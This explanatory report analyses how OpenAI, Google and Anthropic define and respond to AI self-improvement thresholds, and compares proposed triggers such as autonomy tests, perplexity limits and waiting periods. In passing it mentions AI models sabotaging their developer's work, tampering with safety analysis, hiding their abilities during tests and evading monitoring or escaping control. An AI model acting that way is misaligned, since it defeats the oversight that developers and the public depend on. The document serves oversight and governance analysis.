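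OpenAI uses outside testers more for some risks than for others. For the first Astra card, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biological capabilities and the security company Irregular tested its cyber capabilities. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break into hardened software, and OpenAI rated the model Critical. OpenAI published both results.

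The card's section on self-improvement contains no outside tests. OpenAI wrote or adapted the tests, ran them and set the threshold for High. More generally, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. For self-improvement, readers therefore had to rely solely on OpenAI's judgment that 78% was too low.

Outsiders can do some testing without permission. Kinniment and colleagues at METR evaluate public models on abilities relevant to AI research, which is enough for a rough check on clauses about what a model can do. Clauses about pace are much harder to check from outside, because doing so requires the kind of internal records that Anthropic gave METR. The public therefore depends most on the developer's honesty for the clauses that are best at catching human-directed acceleration.

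Regular publication would reduce that dependence. OpenAI argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it wants the field to agree on common measures. Its own September figures were detailed and fairly candid, but readers couldn't tell from them whether the company had crossed its own threshold. To be useful for that, a reporting rule would have to require an estimate of what agents had produced alongside any count of agent-workdays, and let someone outside the company check it.

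## What must a developer do once a threshold is crossed?

A developer that has crossed an AI research threshold must mainly guard the model against theft and argue that it is safe to use. Very little in the three frameworks requires the developer to slow its research. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level, but a laboratory where people direct the work could double its pace of research and stay well below that level. Anthropic announced in late November 2026 that it had slowed part of its work, though its policy did not require this.

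### OpenAI's single safeguard at High

OpenAI lists security controls that meet its High standard as the only safeguard for a model at the High level of self-improvement. A model at the High level in either of its other two categories, biology and cybersecurity, also needs protection against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, OpenAI adds protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.

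The list is oddly short, because a model speeds up OpenAI's research from inside the company. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring a misalignment report for High models with long-range autonomy, but that requirement could miss a model that people direct closely.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November, but this probably changed little in practice. Since August, OpenAI had already required its strictest security for work with Astra models because of their cyber capabilities.

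At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Although this clause requires only that the safeguards be written down, OpenAI would also have to put them in place, because it requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. OpenAI put off defining the Critical standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but a model reached it in cybersecurity before the update.

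### Google's safety case

Google ties its two AI research levels to a security scale from the policy research institute RAND. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, it recommends level 3, which may include controls that stop any employee from accessing the model's weights on their own. For a model that can replace research teams, it recommends level 4, which may add stronger isolation of the weights and better-protected data centres. Google accepts that level 4 may slow innovation considerably. It doesn't think acceleration alone justifies that slowdown, because acceleration also depends on a company's workflows, which a thief who took only the weights would not get.

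Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities. It also believes that its recommendations will have little effect unless the whole field follows them.

Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The argument may rest on monitoring, audits, limits on what the model can access, or training the model to behave well. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk use inside the company. Google doesn't need a safety case to continue development, so it can train the next model before finishing the safety case for the current one.

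The timing is awkward for the lower level because a model reaches that level only after people have used it to speed up research, and by then the model is already in use inside the company. Google could write the safety case earlier, when a model reaches the alert threshold, but it promises only to assess the model then and form a response plan.

### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

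Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide recommendations] unilaterally".

Its own plans for the AI research threshold include these:

- It will pay for ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, whether from staff or from AI systems.
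- It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
- It will improve its own search for ways around its misuse protections until it does better than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are much more demanding than its own plans. Under them, a developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including states and malicious insiders, could steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. On security, Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's level 4, but its own plan is to do research that might get it to that level.

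Anthropic also warns that once AI does much of the research, it may produce much of the analysis behind a safety argument, and a deceptive model could tamper with that analysis. Developers should therefore consider whether key evidence is unreliable. This also applies to the imaginary laboratory with 100 researchers, because its agents draft the analysis that people approve.

The one firm procedural consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review of some Risk Reports. If a report covers models beyond the threshold, and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine each part of the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company, and may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details.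 Outsiders learn more as a result, but Anthropic can continue its research at the same speed during the review.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to hold back alone

Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if its competitors did. Its 2025 rules required at least ASL-4 security, which is supposed to keep out states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. The present policy allows Anthropic to continue without that security after its November determination, which the 2025 rules would have prohibited.

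Anthropic describes a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

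The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because any developer can use it, including the least careful ones. If all of them use it, none will stop, even if every company would prefer that they all did. A promise to hold back is also most useful when holding back would hurt the developer, usually because of competition.

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, which is some evidence that a company can slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause. But OpenAI's delay lasted weeks, and Anthropic was worried about a company that might have to stop for much longer.

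The other two frameworks make smaller allowances for competition. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then announce the change, keep its own protection stronger than the other company's, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. Google may match its security to that of similar models.

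Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model beyond the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Probably neither situation applied in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a large lead would be hard to find. Strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards would be even harder to find. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but the decision would be its own. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers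 create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

### Theft, misuse, sabotage and speed

The measures address four dangers: someone could steal the model, someone could misuse it, the model could sabotage its developer's work, and research could go too fast for everyone else.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | High: security controls | Security level 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation | Research on stronger security; recommends about level 4 to the industry |
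| Misuse | High: nothing specific to self-improvement | Safety case | Tests of its own protections; recommends controls on insiders |
| Sabotage by the model | High: a report, if the model can also work for long periods without direction | Safety case | Logs and behavioural assessments; recommends a strong safety argument |
| Speed of research | Critical: halt until safeguards are ready | No direct limit | Delay in two competitive situations |

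The last row has the least in it, although speed was the main reason for having these thresholds. Better security for the model weights, for example, prevents a thief from starting a second fast-moving AI programme, but it gives governments and safety teams no extra time to prepare for the first.

A developer might reply that it can speed up its safeguards instead of slowing its research. If AI doubled the speed of both safeguard and capability work in the earlier example of filters against biological weapons, the filters would take four and a half months instead of nine, and the dangerous models would arrive in nine months instead of eighteen. The company would still have four and a half months to spare, half its old margin. Speeding up safeguards works only if AI helps safety research as much as it helps capability research, and it would not help a legislature act faster.

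### How much would the measures slow the imaginary laboratory?

If a laboratory were improving its models twice as fast as before while people still approved every experiment, OpenAI's rules would place it at High and require better security. Google's would require security level 3 and a safety case for risky internal uses. Anthropic's policy would require it to publish more and accept outside review. All three would allow it to continue at the doubled pace.

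Google's safety case would come closest to slowing AI research. If the governance body rejected it, researchers would have to stop using the model in high-risk ways, and the model would contribute less to research. How often this happened would depend on which uses Google considers high-risk and how readily it accepts its own safety cases.

Safeguards aimed at other dangers can also slow research. OpenAI reported in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models do. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory can then run its agents only about 83% as much as it could without monitoring (100 / 120).

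Under the earlier assumptions, doubling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. If agents did nearly all of that work and their output fell in proportion to their computation, labour would drop to 7.5 times, and progress would be about 1.87 times as fast as before. Monitoring would therefore reduce the laboratory's acceleration by about an eighth. That loss isn't trivial, but the laboratory could make it up by buying more chips.

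### What OpenAI paused for Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber capabilities shows how the company applies its Critical rules. That summer OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
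| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with many other uses of Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Published the system card that it had promised for the launch |

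OpenAI's best-known pause, which lasted two weeks, was a response to the break-in, not the rating. The rating led to a narrower response. On 7 August OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it already met the new rules, and later moved safety research into the secure systems before other work. The large training run resumed on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it announced the rating.

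OpenAI therefore never halted all development of Astra. It didn't clearly break its framework, because on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. By the time it formally rated Astra Critical, it had new safeguards that it considered good enough, and it announced both conclusions in the same post. Acting on a suspicion was better than waiting for proof, but this order of events meant that the halt clause had no effect when the rating became official.

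The system card followed 27 days after the first warning. Before release, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests where people tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added automated monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

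Much of this would not work for AI research. OpenAI can make a cyber model safer by refusing requests from strangers and choosing its customers carefully, but OpenAI itself is the heaviest user of a model that accelerates AI research, and it wants the model to help. Security and monitoring would still work, since they guard against thieves and against the model itself. If the danger is that new capabilities arrive too fast, OpenAI would have to restrict its own use of the model or greatly expand its capacity for oversight. A Critical standard for self-improvement would have to specify how much restriction or oversight is enough, and the Astra case offers little guidance on that.

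### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described some steps that Anthropic had taken, calling them voluntary and unilateral.

Anthropic's first step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

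The delay is much smaller when measured in time gained for everybody else. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Delaying the training run by six weeks sets progress back by only three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can still look for better algorithms with the help of existing models, and when pretraining starts in January they can use whatever they have found.

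Although the delay hardly affects speed, it may be well worth having as a measure against theft and misalignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the weights better, for example, the next model will be harder to steal from the day it exists.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause reduces misuse by outsiders but doesn't slow research, because Anthropic's own staff can use the unreleased models.

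### Fourteen days without the new model

The other step limits research directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic describes this commitment as an experiment. Häggström quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

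The two-week wait covers human-directed acceleration, because during that time the new model may neither run a project alone nor help a researcher who approves every step. No safeguard in the three frameworks covers this kind of acceleration as plainly. The wait also applies to every such model, without a new judgement about whether it has crossed a threshold.

Waiting to use a new model slows research only modestly, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose a laboratory trains a new leading model every three months, and each makes research a fifth faster than the last. Four 14-day waits add up to 56 days a year. On those days the laboratory works at 83% of the speed the new model would allow, so it loses about nine days of progress a year. The loss grows if the laboratory trains new models more often or if each one speeds up research more.

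Both would happen in a "takeoff", a period in which AI improves itself rapidly, and forecasts for that period give larger numbers:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

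The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) provides the last column, using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The figures are very uncertain, and they assume the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff. Lifland's figures for 60 to 90 days also assume, generously, that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, a two-week wait that Anthropic keeps up would gain several times as much time as its single six-week delay.

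Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total only 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that even this total overstates the time gained, because research continues during each wait.

Much also depends on how Anthropic interprets its promise. It could decide that a small upgrade doesn't advance the frontier, and so skip the wait each time, even if several upgrades together make a large difference. During the 14 days, its staff could use the new model for safety research and learn things that also improve capabilities. The wait is an experiment, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no waiting period, so Anthropic can end the wait without changing the policy.

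Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the wait. A common rule would address Anthropic's worry about competitors that don't slow down, at least American ones. Lifland supports the idea but would like a longer wait and caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four extra months.

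## Would an autonomy test, or another trigger, work better?

An autonomy test is easier to check than a threshold based on pace, but on its own it misses rapid progress directed by people. Every other trigger proposed so far also has a serious weakness. A rule that combined a count of agents' work, a measure of pace and a check on human control would cover more cases than any one of these measures alone.

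### The case for a rule about approval

Many proposals base their limit on human control. The 2024 Beijing statement requires human approval and assistance before an AI system improves itself or builds a new system of similar or greater ability. In September 2025 the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter presented at the United Nations, suggested a ban on systems that could copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, took a similar position on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer: "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

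A rule of this kind is attractive because an outsider can check it. A laboratory's computers can record who or what started each experiment and who approved it. If an examiner picks 300 of last month's experiments at random and finds that a person approved every one before it started, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the month's experiments ran without prior approval. If the share were higher, the sample would very probably have included at least one unapproved experiment.

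The examiner doesn't need to know how fast the company is progressing, or how fast it would have progressed without AI. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on how METR analysed the data, whereas whether somebody approved an experiment is a yes-or-no question. Showing the examiner a log of approvals also reveals fewer of the company's secrets than showing the scores of unreleased models.

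A company can also enforce the rule in advance by setting up its systems so that an agent can't start a large training run until a person unlocks it. The company can't do the same for pace, which it can only forecast or measure afterwards.

Finally, the rule addresses the danger that a threshold based on the pace of research handles worst, which is that AI does all of a laboratory's research without speeding it up. The rule would flag such a laboratory on the first day.

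### Approval in name only

A company could easily avoid crossing the line. Suppose its agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and one employee approves them all. In an eight-hour day, that employee has about 29 seconds for each. All 300 experiments in the examiner's sample would have human approval, but those approvals would provide almost no oversight.

The company could also make each approval cover more. A manager might approve a project to make training 10% more efficient, and the agents might run 10,000 experiments as part of it. Requiring approval for every experiment would prevent this, but it would also forbid harmless automation, such as a program that tries fifty settings overnight.

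Amodei describes how hard it is to draw the line in a passage that Lifland quotes. AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data, so AI already helps to improve AI. The other extreme is what Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding". Taken literally, that phrase excludes a laboratory where even one person occasionally intervenes.

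The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would deal with approval without understanding, because the employee with 29 seconds per experiment could not explain many of them. But an auditor would have to judge whether each explanation is good enough, so the rule would lose some of the clarity that made it attractive. The audits would also miss cases where researchers double the pace while understanding everything they approve.

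The waiting period Amodei favours doesn't rely on autonomy. He describes the danger as research without people, but the waiting period would also slow research with people in charge.

### Counting the agents' work

A regulator could instead set a threshold for the share of research effort that agents carry out. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is one such measure. This trigger would cover research that agents speed up under human direction, because it counts agents' hours regardless of who approved the work. It would also apply early. In about June 2026, agents at OpenAI began to run for more hours than people worked, five months before the company rated a model High.

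An auditor could check the count against computing bills and usage logs, but hours of running time are a poor measure of research. If OpenAI moved its agents to chips that ran them twice as fast, they would do the same research in half the hours, and the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55. A company could lower the ratio that way, or by classing some of its agents as ordinary software. A high count also doesn't show that progress has sped up, so the trigger would often go off in laboratories where nothing alarming was happening.

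### Time horizons and measured pace

Outsiders can run the tests needed for a limit on time horizons, such as the proposal to halt once models succeed half the time at two-month tasks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for an independent body to do the testing, because outside evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on biology, cybersecurity and whether it deliberately underperformed, but none tested self-improvement.

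The proposed limit of two months of work is about 330 hours, roughly twenty times the 16 hours above which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May 2026. METR has since added much longer tasks, but a test with many two-month tasks would be slow and expensive to build because skilled people have to do them first.

The limit might also apply too late to a laboratory that people direct, because it does not account for how much a model with a short horizon can help them. But it would at least apply to a powerful model before anyone used it.

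A threshold based on the measured rate of progress, like Anthropic's, covers human-directed acceleration but takes months to confirm. It can also be crossed when AI has done little of the research. For example, Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% from April 2024, close enough to a doubling that a threshold based only on speed might have counted it.

Epoch AI's study of four measures found that progress sped up on three, all concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models intensively. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may have sped up less. A company judged by a benchmark index could therefore cross the threshold without a general acceleration, or avoid crossing it by neglecting the skills the index covers.

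### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit on general capability removes the need to measure how fast a laboratory is moving, because a faster laboratory reaches the limit sooner. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a way to set such a limit. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures on 22 November to start the discussion.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how well it has learned, a developer gives it text it hasn't seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

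loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures, and the last column below shows them as the typical probability of the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

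| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

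According to the text quoted in Davidmanheim's (2026) *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, his main argument for perplexity is that it could serve as a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". This bears directly on human-directed acceleration, because a model with a loss of 0.70 would breach a limit of 0.72 whether people, agents or both had worked out how to train it.

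The limit could also apply early, because a developer can measure the loss before the later stages of training and before any researcher uses the model. On recent trends, the loss might reach Pachocki's window soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to the window would take roughly three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

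A sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement from February to November does not by itself show that OpenAI's Critical level has been reached, because OpenAI defines that level's fivefold speed-up by generations of models, not by loss. The loss also barely moved in the earlier period, so almost any steady improvement would look fast by comparison. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. OpenAI also used only a small amount of test data, drawn from its own code, so part of the change may come from the measurement.

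On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

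### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, describes his three objections.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between those two models' losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

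A company could also easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to any token that contains one. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, although it might be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones may be hard to distinguish from honest changes to training.

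Even without cheating, companies' scores may not be comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. A regulator could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, so this problem is much smaller than the others.

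Kaplan's last objection is that if developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models with unintended goals. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that, while the limit held, researchers could keep finding better algorithms without using them to train a model. Somebody might steal those discoveries, or the company might use them all at once when the limit rose. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers with enough further training, and could then find ways to build smarter AI under the same limit.

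They still favour the proposal, because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could add to it later. That seems right if the alternative is no common limit. But reinforcement learning produced much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, so a limit on perplexity alone would probably allow a lot of human-directed acceleration.

Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The developers' thresholds already try to measure that speedup, and it would be no easier to measure as part of Kaplan's list. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

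### The triggers side by side

| Trigger | How early it applies | Human-directed acceleration | How a company could get round it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy test | As soon as research runs without approval | Missed | Very easily, with nominal approvals | An outsider with access to logs |
| Agents' share of research effort | Early, often before progress speeds up | Caught, along with many harmless cases | Easily, through faster chips or new definitions | An outsider with access to logs and computing bills |
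| Time horizon | Before use, if testers have long enough tasks | Caught only if the models also work well alone | With a model that hides its ability | Anyone for public models; unreleased ones need the company's consent |
| Measured rate of progress | Late, unless the company acts on a forecast | Caught if large | Through the choice of baseline and benchmarks | An outsider with access to internal models and records |
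| Limit on perplexity | Before use | Caught if it improves pretraining | By worsening the score or shifting effort to later training | An outsider with a shared test set and access to the training code |

The triggers that are easiest to check are poor measures of how fast AI is improving. The measured rate of progress is the most relevant trigger, but it requires the most access and judgement. A regulator could use one of the easier checks to decide when it is worth measuring the rate of progress.

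### A combined rule

One such rule could have three parts:

1. **Access.** Once agents run for more hours in a month than researchers work, outside examiners gain access to the company's logs, staff and unreleased models.
2. **Pace.** The company needs stronger safeguards if the examiners' best estimate is that its models are improving at least 1.5 times as fast as a baseline fixed in advance.
3. **Control.** It also needs them if research runs without approval, or if researchers can't explain the experiments they approved. The examiners pick 60 at random, and the company passes if its researchers can explain them all.

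The safeguards would include better security, a safety case and a waiting period before researchers use a new model to build the next one. Meeting either the pace or the control condition would be enough to require them.

At 1.5 times the pace, a company would still have some time to prepare. In the earlier example of filters against biological weapons, it would finish the filters three months before the dangerous models arrived.

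A lower threshold also allows for measurement error. If estimates for other companies had errors about as large as METR's for Anthropic, a laboratory that had doubled its pace would be measured below 2 about half the time, but below 1.5 only about 4% of the time. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms. A laboratory that was only a quarter faster would be measured above 1.5 about one time in eight. These figures cover only statistical error, and a badly chosen benchmark could add more.

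The access condition is a rough substitute for working out how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is among the hardest things to estimate. In April 2024, when Epoch AI's index sped up, agents were doing far too little research to trigger access to the records. A laboratory that ran many agents but owed its speed to a human discovery would also need the safeguards, but its progress would leave everyone else with just as little time.

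The five imaginary laboratories would fare as follows.

| Laboratory | Examiners get access | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People approve every step; progress doubles | Yes, if the AI tools are agents | Yes, because of pace |
| People approve every step; progress is a quarter faster | Probably | Only if researchers can't explain what they approved |
| People approve every step; AI offsets slower compute growth | Probably | Only if researchers can't explain what they approved |
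| AI works alone at the old pace | Yes | Yes, because of control |
| Model could replace the staff; nobody uses it | No | No |

The rule doesn't cover an unused model because every part of the rule depends on what the laboratory is doing. Anthropic's and Google's substitution clauses cover such a model, so the rule should add to those clauses instead of replacing them. Neither the rule nor the clauses would cover a new model that could double the pace under human direction but hasn't yet done any research. If the waiting period applied to every new frontier model, examiners could at least test that model before researchers began to use it.

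The rule's measure of pace would also leave out discoveries that a company hadn't yet used. A company could spend six months finding better algorithms, delay its next training run, and show no acceleration on any index until it trained a model with all of them. The examiners might still learn of the discoveries from the staff.

Speed is also a practical problem, since METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Examiners already working inside the company could reach a judgement sooner. Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and they have begun work. He says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

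### What the laws require

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a threshold for the speed of AI research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering research inside a company. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

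But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a list: serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The list doesn't include faster AI research. A company that doubled the pace of its AI research while its researchers approved every experiment could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report the speedup. The "human oversight" wording resembles an autonomy test.

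SB 53 also applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later stages of training. That threshold may already be out of date. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and many with far fewer. On a plain reading, the law doesn't count those as frontier models, although Anthropic still has the duties of a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold. Faster algorithmic progress makes the problem worse, because it lets a company build the same capabilities with less computation.

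As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and leaves much the same gap on the pace of research. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but this requirement does not cover a research programme speeding up.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, deals with AI research more directly. It lists the capability to automate AI research among the things signatories should consider when looking for serious risks, and mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible source of loss of control. However, signatories set their own risk levels, and the Code specifies no rate of progress. The AI Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so they may largely not apply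 to a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

The legislation Amodei proposed in November would go further. It would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it would let the government block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports both measures but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because no one can yet measure the risk well.
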